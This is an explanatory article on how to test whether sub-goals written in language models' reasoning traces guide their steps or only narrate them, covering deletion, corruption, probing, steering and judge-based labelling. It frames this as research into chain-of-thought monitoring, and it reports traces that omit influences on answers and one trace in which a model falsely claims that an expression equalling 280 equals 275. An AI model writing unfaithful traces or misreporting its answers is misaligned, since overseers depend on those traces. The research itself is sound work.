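# Stated sub-goals in language models: how to test whether they are planning or after-the-fact narration

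## What would make a stated sub-goal part of a plan

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many now work through a problem in writing before they answer, often stating intermediate goals such as finding x and then using it to get y. Some of these stated sub-goals may be planning, some may report planning inside the model, and some may have no bearing on what the model does next. The difference matters in practice because leading AI developers already read such text for signs of misbehaviour (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*).

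Countdown, a number puzzle that researchers often use to test models, makes a convenient example. The player receives a few numbers and a target, and must reach the target by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, give the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 with the target 32. A model might write the following (the puzzle is theirs, the wording an invention for illustration):

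> I need 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. First make 29, since 29 + 3 = 32. 25 + 4 = 29, and 29 + 3 = 32, but that leaves 30 unused. Drop that. 32 is 8 × 4, so make 8 from 25, 30 and 3 instead. 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32.

The model states one sub-goal, "make 29", then gives a reason for dropping it and adopts another, "make 8". The reason is sound, since no way of combining 29, 30 and 3 gives 32, and the later steps fit the new sub-goal. But the text alone doesn't show whether "make 8" influenced the choice of 30 − 25 as the next step. A model that tends to subtract neighbouring numbers early on would have written the same line.

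Real traces are messier. In one from *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model has to make 275 from eight numbers that add up to 298, and it proposes to "reduce the total by 23" through subtraction or division. Subtraction alone can't do this, because changing a plus to a minus lowers the sum by twice the number, which is always even, and 23 is odd. After more than fifty failed attempts, the model gives an expression that equals 280 and claims that it equals 275.

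### Traces and the models that write them

A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before its answer or action. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace first. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, and the reward often depends on little more than the answer. In Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown training, a correct answer received a reward of 1.0 and a correct format received a bonus of 0.1. The trace received no reward for accurately describing the model's computation.

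*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines externalized reasoning as reasoning in which a system produces explicit intermediate steps that an observer can inspect, check or reuse. That makes visibility the criterion. Whether the model itself depends on the steps is a separate matter, and there is a good argument that on hard problems it must. Most current language models are transformers, networks that compute each token in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers. A result that emerges in a late layer cannot travel back to an earlier one within the same pass. Once the model has written the result down, every layer can use it in the passes that follow. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that for sufficiently difficult tasks transformers must use the trace as working memory. The claim has a limit, which the same paper states: some of the reasoning has to appear in the trace,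 but other relevant reasoning may stay out of it. (Some researchers go much further and deny that anyone should read traces as thinking at all.)

Other traces look very little like working memory. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classified 697 incorrect traces and 305 correct ones from a task that involves counting. In 57 traces, the model named a value before counting anything, then produced checks that agreed with it. Another 47 described a method but showed no work that a reader could check. For some providers, the visible trace is only a paraphrase of a hidden one, so outside evaluators can study only a summary. In a more extreme Countdown case from *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026), the trace had shrunk to one false equation, 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406, whose left side equals 504. When the researchers forced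 a model of this kind to write more, its reasoning contradicted its answer.

### Search, means-ends analysis and planning

Classical AI describes problem solving as search through states. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) describes Countdown this way. A state is the set of numbers still available, and a move replaces two of them with the result of an operation on them. Starting with four numbers, the player chooses from six pairs and four operations, then three pairs, then one, which gives (6 × 4) × (3 × 4) × (1 × 4) = 1,152 paths. The successful path in the trace above runs from {25, 30, 3, 4} through {5, 3, 4} and {8, 4} to {32}. A sub-goal is an intermediate state to reach, here {8, 4}.

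In these terms, "Drop that" means leaving a branch and returning to an earlier state. Nothing in an ordinary trace ensures that a model does this when it writes the phrase. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) builds this meaning in by training a small model on search records in which a special BACK token marks each return from an abandoned branch to an earlier state.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon defined a precise role for sub-goals in 1957 with means-ends analysis, the method used by the General Problem Solver, which they wrote with J. C. Shaw. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference and looks for an operation that reduces it. If the current state does not meet the operation's preconditions, meeting them becomes the sub-goal, and the program repeats the procedure for that sub-goal.

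Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving blocks between stacks, illustrates the method. The player can lift only a "clear" block, one with nothing on top of it. Both blocks must be clear before the player can put block b3 on block b16, so clearing each one becomes a sub-goal. *HyperTree Planning* (2025) contains solutions that label such sub-goals ("to get the blue block clear") above the moves that serve them. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), a model has to put b3 on b16 when there are seven blocks on top of b3 and three on top of b16. It writes that it has "a plan for clearing b3" and then takes the piles apart block by block.

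In the General Problem Solver, removing a sub-goal from memory changes which operations the program selects. A sub-goal stated in a language model's trace may not affect the model's choices in this way. The Blocksworld prompt listed its facts in no particular order, and *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* suggests that the model mentioned stacks because of prior knowledge of the puzzle, probably not because of those facts. A model with that much prior knowledge may also know how Blocksworld solutions are usually written. Legal moves are weak evidence too, because a Blocksworld plan may satisfy every precondition for many steps while postponing a necessary sub-goal, as *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) points out.

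A system is planning when it chooses its present steps because of later steps or goals it represents, so that changing those representations would change the present steps. The General Problem Solver works this way by design, and the same definition can be used for models that lack that design.

A Countdown problem from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) illustrates the definition. The task is to reach 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50, and the solution is 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30, 720 ÷ 30 = 24. The first step moves away from 24 and is useful only because of the division at the end. A model that plans represents that division, or the need for a large number to divide, when it writes the first step. The paper also measures how often the equations that models write in Countdown are arithmetically correct, and interprets the errors as a sign that a model without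 planning ability detects only at the end that it cannot reach the target.

The definition does not require the plan to be good. "Make 29" counts as planning if it guided the step 25 + 4, even though it did not lead to a solution. The representation can be in the written text or in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token.

### Four readings of the same trace

Suppose an evaluator stops the model just after it writes "so make 8 from 25, 30 and 3 instead" and wants to know what role that sentence plays. Four answers are possible.

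On the text-as-plan reading, the written sub-goal itself guides the next steps. The model writes 30 − 25 and then adds 3 because the trace now contains the aim of making 8.

On the report reading, the planning is real and happens in the model's activations, which already represent the 8 and steer the arithmetic. The sentence describes this more or less accurately but is not part of the planning.

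A text may also help for reasons other than what it says, which is the incidental-help reading. Each extra token gives the model another pass of computation, and writing in the style of careful problem solving may itself make the model more likely to succeed. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) lists as possibilities both extra computation at answer time and steganography, in which the text carries information in a form other than its plain meaning.

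The last account is post-hoc narration, where the text reads like a decision about something already settled by other means. On this account, the model has in effect already fixed on (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, which is called pre-commitment, and the sub-goal plays no part in producing that result. The sub-goal can come before the answer and still be narration. As *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* observes, sampling the reasoning before the answer does not make the reasoning the cause of the answer.

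The evaluator can delete the sentence and let the model continue. She can also change it, for example to "32 is 2 × 16, so make 2 from 25, 30 and 3 instead". The arithmetic is correct and the sub-goal is attainable (30 − 25 − 3 = 2), but it will not solve the puzzle. If she has access to the model's activations, she can also examine them before the sentence appears.

Researchers can look inside a model with two tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as the coming sub-goal, from the model's activations. If it succeeds before the model has written the sub-goal, the information was there early, though the model may not have been using it. Activation steering tests for use by adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, for example one associated with a different sub-goal. If the following steps change to match, the model was using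 what that direction represents. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) combines the two, decoding and steering answers that a model has already committed to.

| Reading | Sentence deleted | "Make 8" changed to "make 2" | Activations before the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text as plan | The steps lose their direction, or the model writes the sub-goal again | The steps follow the new aim: 30 − 25 = 5, 5 − 3 = 2 | No sub-goal that guides the steps yet |
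| Report | The steps stay the same | The steps still lead to 8 | The 8 is present, and steering it changes the steps |
| Incidental help | Success falls, unless suitable filler takes the sentence's place | The steps still lead to 8 | Neither the 8 nor the answer need be present |
| Post-hoc narration | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | The answer is present, and steering the 8 changes nothing |

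These predictions are for pure cases. If the sentence is deleted, the model can work out again that 32 is 8 × 4, so an unchanged outcome does not prove that the model wasn't using the sentence. Altering the sentence may disturb an internal plan as well as a written one. A single trace can also contain both narration and planning, since "make 29" might be narration while "make 8" is a working plan.

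### Why an effect on the outcome is not enough

Suppose an evaluator deleted the sub-goal from a hundred such traces and the share of solved puzzles fell from a hypothetical 80 per cent to 50. Post-hoc narration would then look unlikely for many of those traces. Text-as-plan and incidental help would both remain possible, because both predict that the sentence matters. Deleting it removes the aim of making 8, but also about fifteen tokens of computation and some methodical prose.

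To separate them, the evaluator has to vary the content of the text while keeping its amount and style constant. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists suitable ways to do this: inserting mistakes, paraphrasing the reasoning, and replacing it with meaningless filler tokens. If filler works as well as the sub-goal, the content was not needed. If a paraphrase with the same meaning ruins the result, the result depended on something other than that meaning. An inserted mistake is most informative when following it would lead to a specific wrong step. If accuracy falls after the change to "make 2", the edit might only have confused the model, whereas a model that goes on to write 5 − 3 = 2 has followed what the sentence says.

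There is some evidence against the simplest form of incidental help, in which any extra tokens will do. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on example traces before training it with reinforcement learning on Countdown. Examples with backtracking and related behaviours led to large gains. With empty traces, or traces of matching length filled with placeholder tokens, the model stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent, the same level as without the fine-tuning. But examples that showed the right behaviours and reached wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones. Since the form of the reasoning mattered and the correctness of the solutions hardly did, a subtler version of incidental help remains possible. These results concern what training examples teach, so they cannot settle what one sentence does in one finished trace.

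Bürger and colleagues show from another side how little follows when a trace makes a difference. They asked models for hard diagnoses, among other tasks, and measured whether the traces mention the patient attributes that influenced the answer. Let p₁ be the rate of correct diagnoses with an attribute present and p₀ the rate without it. Then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the attribute influenced. With rates of 50 and 40 per cent, for example, R is 0.2, and at least a fifth of the traces behind correct answers ought to mention the attribute. To exclude answers that the model had ready from the start, they kept only cases in which it gave the correct diagnosis without a trace less than 1 per cent of the time. Among correct answers of this kind on a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex had an influence in at least 19 per cent and a clinical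 attribute in at least 24 per cent. The traces almost never said so.

Their explanation extends easily to sub-goals. A model may need the trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account in a single pass that leaves nothing in writing. The answer then depends both on the trace and on something outside it. This is evidence that the trace omits something, but it does not show that the written steps had no effect, and the unit conversion in the example plainly had one. The measure also applies only to collections of traces, not to individual ones. And a trace that the model needs as a whole can still contain narration, since the answer may be fixed halfway through and the later sub-goals may not affect it. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become informative about a factor once the model has to spend many consecutive passes on it, which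 would make them more informative about long, difficult sub-goals than about "make 8".

### When people think aloud

Psychologists argued over the same problem in human subjects decades earlier. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that thinking aloud is reliable when people voice, during the task, information that is already in short-term memory because they are attending to it. Their reports become unreliable when they are asked about something they never attended to, because they then have to infer an answer.

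Sub-goals were one of their examples. If subjects merely say that they used sub-goals, that is weak evidence that they did, because they could say so without recalling the solution. If they immediately name specific sub-goals that are relevant to the problem and fit other evidence of how they solved it, the report is much stronger evidence. By this standard, "make 8 from 25, 30 and 3" is better evidence than "let me break this into steps". The standard is weaker for language models, though, because they have been trained on so many worked solutions that they may produce specific, relevant sub-goals from familiarity alone.

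Another difference is that the think-aloud method treats speech as a passive by-product of thinking, which is doubtful from the outset for a language model because each token it writes becomes input to the next. Smagorinsky challenged this view for people, maintaining that putting thoughts into speech takes thinking to a new level of articulation. Ericsson and Simon (1998) answered in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* by contrasting thinking aloud with describing and explaining one's thoughts.

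In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people failed to notice what had influenced them. They concluded that people explain their behaviour from general theories about what causes what, and that these explanations are right only when the theory happens to fit. In one of the experiments, Bem and McConnell had subjects write essays against their own opinions, which shifted those opinions, and then asked what they had thought a week before. The subjects reported that they had held their present view all along. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called the review selective and argued that its data could reflect subjects' guesses about what the experimenters wanted. Ericsson and Simon replied that the inaccurate reports came from questions about things the subjects had never attended to. Even so, a correct explanation does not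 prove access to the process behind the behaviour, and neither does a plausible sub-goal in a model's trace.

Both sides assumed that the report had a definite process to match. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, an anthropological study of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, questioned how far plans determine action. She treated plans as resources for deliberating about action. A plan stated beforehand is necessarily vague, because nobody can foresee the circumstances. Accounts given afterwards leave out the improvisation and make the action look as if it had followed the plan. People often recognise a state of affairs as their goal only once they have reached it. Suchman compared a plan to a map, which helps a traveller who can also look at the terrain. On this view, "make 8" could loosely guide the arithmetic as one resource among several. Its role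 would then fall between being the plan and being narration, a possibility researchers have begun to examine in coding agents.

She also recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel that is relevant to anyone who reads traces. Students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students found coherent advice in the answers. When an answer contradicted an earlier one, some concluded that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime and changed his mind.

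## Finding and counting sub-goals and revisions in a reasoning trace

An evaluator has to find a stated sub-goal before she can delete or alter it. She can do this by eye in a four-number puzzle, but it is harder in longer problems. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 455.6 units per trace, each about a sentence long, for the reasoning model QwQ-32B on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition. For traces that long, researchers usually have a second language model, known as a judge, label the units, and they compare a sample of its labels with human ones. The full procedure is to obtain the complete trace, split it into units, label each unit by its function, check the labels against those of human coders, and only then count the sub-goals and revisions.

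### Splitting the trace

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, published the instructions they gave their judge, GPT-5.4, for analysing their own 15-billion-parameter reasoning model. The judge must split the trace into consecutive segments that reproduce the original exactly when joined. It must also continue past the first stated answer, because models often go back to check or rework it. An evaluator should use a few lines of code to check that the joined segments match the full trace, because the instructions also let the judge return only the beginning of a trace that is too long for one response, and any revisions near the end would be missing from the count.

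These instructions leave the size of a segment to the judge. Lee and colleagues use a stricter rule, counting each sentence as one unit unless its clauses do different jobs. They split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into a calculation and a plan to verify it. Coarser schemes work with paragraphs. One, developed for DeepSeek-R1, divides a trace into a definition of the problem, a first solution, repeated reconstructions and a final decision. This gives a usable outline of a long trace but misses any sub-goal that the model states and drops within one paragraph.

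### Four common labels

Many studies start from four behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues named. Pardinas and colleagues define them roughly as follows (the examples come from the puzzle with 25, 30, 3 and 4):

- Sub-goal setting: proposing an intermediate target before working on it. "Make 8 from 25, 30 and 3."
- Backtracking: acknowledging that a line of work has failed and turning to another. "Drop that. Try multiplying by 4 instead."
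- Verification: checking a result already computed against a condition. "That is 23, not 32."
- Backward chaining: starting from the desired result and asking what must hold for it. "For the last step to be 8 × 4, the other numbers must give 8."

Of the four labels, backtracking is the closest to a revision, which means explicitly replacing one sub-goal or approach with another. The label requires both an admission of failure and a new direction, so "that can't be right" is not enough by itself. The other four labels (problem setup, forward reasoning, final answer and non-productive steps) cover the rest, and each unit receives exactly one of the eight.

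Other researchers group the same behaviours differently. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count sub-goal setting and summarization as "planning", and backward chaining, verification, backtracking and anticipation as "self-reflection". They found that self-reflection contributed very little on problems that a model solved only after reinforcement learning. But backward chaining means working back from a goal to its preconditions, as the General Problem Solver did, and most people would call that planning. A reader who knows only the headline result would not guess that backward chaining was counted as self-reflection.

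### One trace under two definitions

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, adopted the prompt that Gandhi and colleagues wrote. It defines sub-goal setting as breaking a problem down into smaller, intermediate goals, and the definition does not mention when the model has to announce them. A coder who reads it generously can therefore count headings such as "Step 1" and "Step 2". The definition used by Pardinas and colleagues excludes them, because it requires an explicit target before the work begins. Here is an invented trace of ten sentences under both:

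| | Sentence | Generous reading | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. | none | Problem setup |
| 2 | Step 1: 30 − 25 = 5. | Sub-goal setting | Forward reasoning |
| 3 | Step 2: 5 × 4 = 20. | Sub-goal setting | Forward reasoning |
| 4 | Step 3: 20 + 3 = 23. | Sub-goal setting | Forward reasoning |
| 5 | That is 23, not 32. | Verification | Verification |
| 6 | This won't work, so I'll save the 4 for the end. | Backtracking | Backtracking |
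| 7 | For the last step to be 8 × 4, the other numbers must give 8. | Backward chaining | Backward chaining |
| 8 | So the next task is to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. | Sub-goal setting | Sub-goal setting |
| 9 | 30 − 25 + 3 = 8. | none | Forward reasoning |
| 10 | 8 × 4 = 32, so the answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. | none | Final answer |

The trace has four sub-goals under the generous reading and one under the strict definition. The three extra ones are all in the failed attempt, and none of them names a target. For example, "Step 2: 5 × 4 = 20" is just a numbered calculation.

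Even the strict count is unstable. Pardinas and colleagues tell their judge to relabel a unit as non-productive if its claim has already appeared, and sentence 8 arguably repeats sentence 7. A judge that treats it as a repeat would count no sub-goals. If the model had written the two sentences as one, the judge would have to choose between backward chaining and sub-goal setting, and could again count none. The strict prompt also lists "first, let's..." and "let's start by..." as signs of a sub-goal, but models use both phrases to start calculations with no stated target.

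### Presence, frequency and learned taxonomies

The two definitions agree if the evaluator records only whether a trace contains a sub-goal, because both find at least one. But nearly every behaviour appears at least once in a long trace, so coding for presence does little to distinguish long traces from one another.

In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) collected 24,444 traces from 12 open models and tried to identify which of two models had written a trace from its labelled behaviours. For the smallest and largest models of the Qwen3 family, counting how often each behaviour occurred improved accuracy by 3 to 14 per cent over recording only whether it occurred. On hard science and mathematics problems, the presence of behaviours often failed to distinguish even models built on different base models, which suggests that they used similar strategies in different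 amounts.

The frequency of sub-goals can be measured per step or per token, and the choice affects the result. After reinforcement learning, Pardinas and colleagues' model wrote about as many steps as before, but its steps in correct responses were about 35 per cent shorter. The share of steps that set a sub-goal rose from 0.5 to 1.4 per cent, nearly a threefold increase. If steps shortened by the same proportion in all responses, the number of sub-goals per token rose more than fourfold.

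Chen and colleagues also tested an alternative to fixing the labels in advance. A language model compares two traces from different models on the same problem and describes how they differ. It then labels further traces for those features, and a simple statistical classifier learns to predict from the labels which model wrote each trace. When the classifier gets one wrong, the language model examines that case and proposes new features. For models of different sizes, the resulting taxonomy beat the fixed list of Gandhi and colleagues by 11.7 per cent on average. It also included habits that nobody had listed, such as circular reasoning in small models and writing out structural formulas of molecules.

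For counting sub-goals, however, the fixed list is better. The learned taxonomy contains behaviours that distinguish two models, so it may omit stating sub-goals if both models do it equally often. It may also miss some differences, as the paper presenting it acknowledges.

### Lists and graphs

Lee and colleagues use a discourse graph to record which calculation belongs to which sub-goal, which a flat list of labels does not show. The units of a trace are nodes, and labelled links run from earlier nodes to later ones. There are 8 node labels and 14 link labels. In the ten-sentence trace, sentence 8 would be a Planning node, with an "execute" link to the calculation in sentence 9 that carries it out. Other links mark where the trace splits a plan into finer ones ("decompose") or switches to an alternative ("backtrack").

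Their Planning label covers much more than sub-goal setting. It includes announcements such as "Let me calculate the numerator:" and even "Final Answer:", so counting Planning nodes would greatly overstate the number of sub-goals.

The graph is clearly better than a flat list for identifying revisions. In a flat list, a proof by contradiction can look like a change of mind because it adopts a false assumption on purpose and then rejects it. So can a search through cases, which takes up one option after another. Because the graph marks assumptions and what refutes them, Lee and colleagues could identify 161 proofs by contradiction and 2,514 patterns of case-by-case search in 1,260 traces. The links also show which steps the final answer builds on. In the reasoning models, 79.6 per cent of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned the branch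 containing them.

### How often the behaviours occur, and how reliable the labels are

In the table below, the shares come from Pardinas and colleagues' model on AIME 2025, before and after reinforcement learning. The agreement figures come from Kim and colleagues, who used looser definitions and different traces, with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the second judge.

| Label | Share of steps before | Share of steps after | Agreement with second judge | Agreement with a human |
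|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5.3% | 8.1% | .995 | .981 |
| Backtracking | 5.6% | 6.4% | .829 | .921 |
| Sub-goal setting | 0.5% | 1.4% | .810 | .559 |
| Backward chaining | about 0% | 1.0% | .756 | .578 |

The two behaviours most closely related to planning are the rarest, and they are also the ones on which judge and human agree least. When a behaviour is this rare, small error rates do a lot of damage. Suppose a judge finds every real sub-goal, at 1.4 per cent of steps, and wrongly applies the label to just 1 per cent of the other steps. About four in ten of its sub-goals would then be false. Pardinas and colleagues report no human check of their labels, so the rise from 0.5 to 1.4 per cent is suggestive at best. (AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems.)

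Kim and colleagues computed their agreement figures on 80 traces, 50 of them from a small model during training. The measure is an intraclass correlation, which for two raters is

ICC = (T − E) / (T + E)

where T is the variation in counts between traces and E is the variation left over after removing each rater's general tendency to count high or low. A value of 1 means that the raters' counts rise and fall together perfectly. Because the formula removes the general tendency, a judge who finds exactly three more sub-goals than the human in every trace still scores 1. The generous and strict readings above differ by exactly three. Evaluators who care about the number itself should therefore compare the average counts as well.

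For sub-goals, the two judges agreed with each other (.810) much more than the first judge agreed with the human (.559). A second model is therefore a poor substitute for a human coder here, because both models may make the same mistakes about what counts as a sub-goal.

People can apply a detailed scheme consistently if they have good guidelines. Four of the researchers behind *ReasoningFlow* labelled 31 traces by hand, two to each trace. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

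α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

and reached .885 for nodes and .919 for links. Both coders received the same segmentation, so these figures leave out disagreement about where to cut. The most frequent dispute over nodes was whether something was Reasoning or another type. One coder labelled "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X" as Reasoning and the other as Planning, and this is just the kind of sentence that an evaluator looking for sub-goals has to decide about.

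Automatic labelling did well on nodes and considerably worse on links. Against the human labels, the best judges reached F1 scores of .865 for nodes and .646 for links. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true labels found, and 1 is perfect. When the researchers instead corrected 30 automatically labelled traces, the scores were .909 for nodes and .869 for links. Some of that improvement may come from the method, because people correcting existing labels are likely to leave doubtful ones unchanged.

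### How counts go wrong

Formatting also inflates the counts of labels other than sub-goal setting. Chen and colleagues found that Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, when predicting the output of short programs, repeatedly checked whether its answer was in the required format. A judge can label such a check as verification even though it has nothing to do with the solution. Another model, trained to reason about code, wrote a Python function for 20 per cent of the mathematics problems it received, and code has its own step-by-step layout. An evaluator can remove headings and numbering from a sample of traces and label them again. If the number of sub-goals falls sharply, the judge was mostly labelling formatting as sub-goals.

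Judges can also attribute intentions to the model that it never stated. A judge given the whole trace, in which 30 − 25 = 5 leads to 8 and then to 32, may label that first subtraction as a step towards making 8. This would help explain the low agreement on sub-goals and backward chaining, since a sentence such as "that is 23, not 32" can be identified as verification from its wording, whereas identifying a sub-goal depends on what a step is for. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation. Two easy precautions are to show the judge the trace only up to the unit in question and to require it to quote the words that name the target.

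Better labelling can't help when the provider of a proprietary model returns only a paraphrase of the trace. A summary of the ten sentences might read: "The model tried one combination, then decided to make 8 and multiply by 4." This omits the verification and the backward chaining. The summary could be the same if the model had calculated 30 − 25 + 3 and only afterwards noticed that 8 × 4 is 32, in which case it would include a sub-goal that the trace never contained. Counts from summaries therefore depend on the summariser as well as the model, so most studies use open-weight models, whose full traces anyone can generate.

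Lee and colleagues expect other reasoning models to resemble the open ones. They compared how often each combination of two node labels and a link occurs in different models, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was only 0.010 between the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.083 between two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3. This is good evidence that reasoning models with different origins converge on a similar style, but all the models were open-weight, so applying the result to proprietary models is an extrapolation.

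### From a count to a claim about planning

Higher counts of sub-goals and revisions sometimes accompany better performance. Kim and colleagues steered a small reasoning model by strengthening an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Its accuracy on Countdown rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and the average trace gained 5.8 verifications, 0.9 instances of backtracking, 0.8 of backward chaining and 0.6 sub-goals. In their statistical model, the feature's effect on accuracy was .066 through these behaviours and .228 directly, so the behaviours accounted for less than a quarter of the total effect. Even that share rests on correlation, because the researchers changed only the feature and did not change the sub-goals directly.

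A discourse graph links a plan to the step that executes it, but these links record how a reader understands the text, rather than whether the plan influenced the step. Lee and colleagues compared the links with a causal measure that blocks the model's access to one step and records how much the probabilities of the words in a later step change. For QwQ-32B on competition problems, this measure predicted the links hardly better than a rule that always picks the nearest earlier steps. The causal measure may be noisy over long distances, so the mismatch does not prove that the links are wrong. But it does mean that an "execute" link from "make 8" to 30 − 25 + 3 is no evidence that the first produced the second. A carefully checked count can establish that a model writes sub-goals and revisions, and how often it does so under a given definition, but not that any of them guided what the model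 did next.

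## Removing or changing a stated sub-goal to see what follows

An evaluator can test a stated sub-goal by interfering with it and watching what the model does next. She can stop the model and demand an answer, delete the sentence that states the sub-goal, put an error into it, have the model write that part again, or leave it in place but block the model's access to it. These methods often give different results for the same sentence, mostly because they leave the model different amounts of work to do afterwards.

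### Forcing an early answer

The method that takes the least compute is to cut the trace off just before or just after a sentence, append a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record what the model writes. Repeating this many times at each point gives two distributions of answers. The further apart they are, the more important the sentence appears.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tried this on the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and chose ten problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, giving 20 traces with an average of 144 sentences. At each sentence, they made the model give an answer 100 times. They left out sentences that came after the model had settled on an answer.

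By this measure, calculations matter most. In the puzzle with 25, 30, 3 and 4, if the evaluator stops the model after "make 8 from 25, 30 and 3", the model has to answer before doing the arithmetic and will probably fail with or without the sub-goal. Two lines later, after 5 + 3 = 8, the answer is within reach, so the measure attributes the success entirely to the arithmetic. Forced answering measures what the model can already answer, which makes useful plans look unnecessary because their benefit comes later.

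### Deleting a step

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that removing half of a model's reasoning steps barely affected its performance, but omits how the researchers chose the steps. In the original study, *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored every step for its influence on the answer, removed the lowest-scoring 50 per cent and prompted the model again with the shortened trace. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH. When they removed the highest-scoring steps instead, accuracy fell quickly.

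The researchers also cut these steps from finished traces. This matters for sub-goals because deleting "make 8" from the finished Countdown trace leaves 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 × 4 = 32 in place. The answer can still be read from those lines, even though the sub-goal may have been the reason the model wrote them. To find out whether it was, the evaluator has to delete the sub-goal and everything after it, then let the model continue.

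Their measure, the True-Thinking Score (TTS), combines two comparisons. Take the answer that the model gives after its full trace, and let P be the probability it assigns to that answer when forced to respond right after a given step. Then

TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|)

where N is the change in P when the step is altered and everything before it is intact, and S is the same change when the numbers in all the earlier steps have been altered as well. N captures whether the step is necessary, and S whether it can support the answer without much help. Suppose that altering a step lowers P from 0.90 to 0.88 in the intact trace, and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the damaged one. The score is ½ (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11. To alter a step, the researchers shifted its numbers by up to 3. If it had no numbers, they simply dropped it.

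Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On MATH, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this measure, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a typical example, a model solving a geometry problem has already found a length of 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute" and works out the same number to more decimal places. Each step of that check scored below 0.005.

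The label "decorative" seems right for repeated checks like this one. There is also some evidence from the models' activations that the score measures something real. The researchers took cases in which a model had ignored a corrupted step and steered its activations along the direction that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, at the most effective layer, this turned 55.0 per cent of the correct answers on one set of competition problems into wrong ones, compared with 4.0 per cent for a random direction of the same size.

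For sub-goals, however, the score has the same weakness as forced answering, because the model must answer immediately after the step. At "make 8", P may be close to zero with or without the alteration, so the score is close to zero even though the sentence guides all the remaining arithmetic. A high share of decorative steps is therefore good evidence that calculations and checks are redundant, but poor evidence that stated sub-goals do nothing.

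Deleting a step also does not stop the model from working it out again. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models on mathematical problems with damaged reasoning traces. Skipped steps reduced small models' accuracy by about 10 per cent, whereas inserted arithmetic errors, which give the model a wrong number to build on, reduced it by 50 to 60 per cent.

### Corrupting a step and letting the model continue

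In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) use a test they call continuation-based causal testing. They take a question that the model has answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupt one step, discard everything after it, and let the model continue from there. The model may ignore the error (bypass), point it out and recover (self-correction), or follow it to a wrong answer (error propagation).

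The table gives the share of continuations that ended in error propagation, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets. GSM8K has school-level word problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and BBH has tasks chosen for their difficulty.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
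| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

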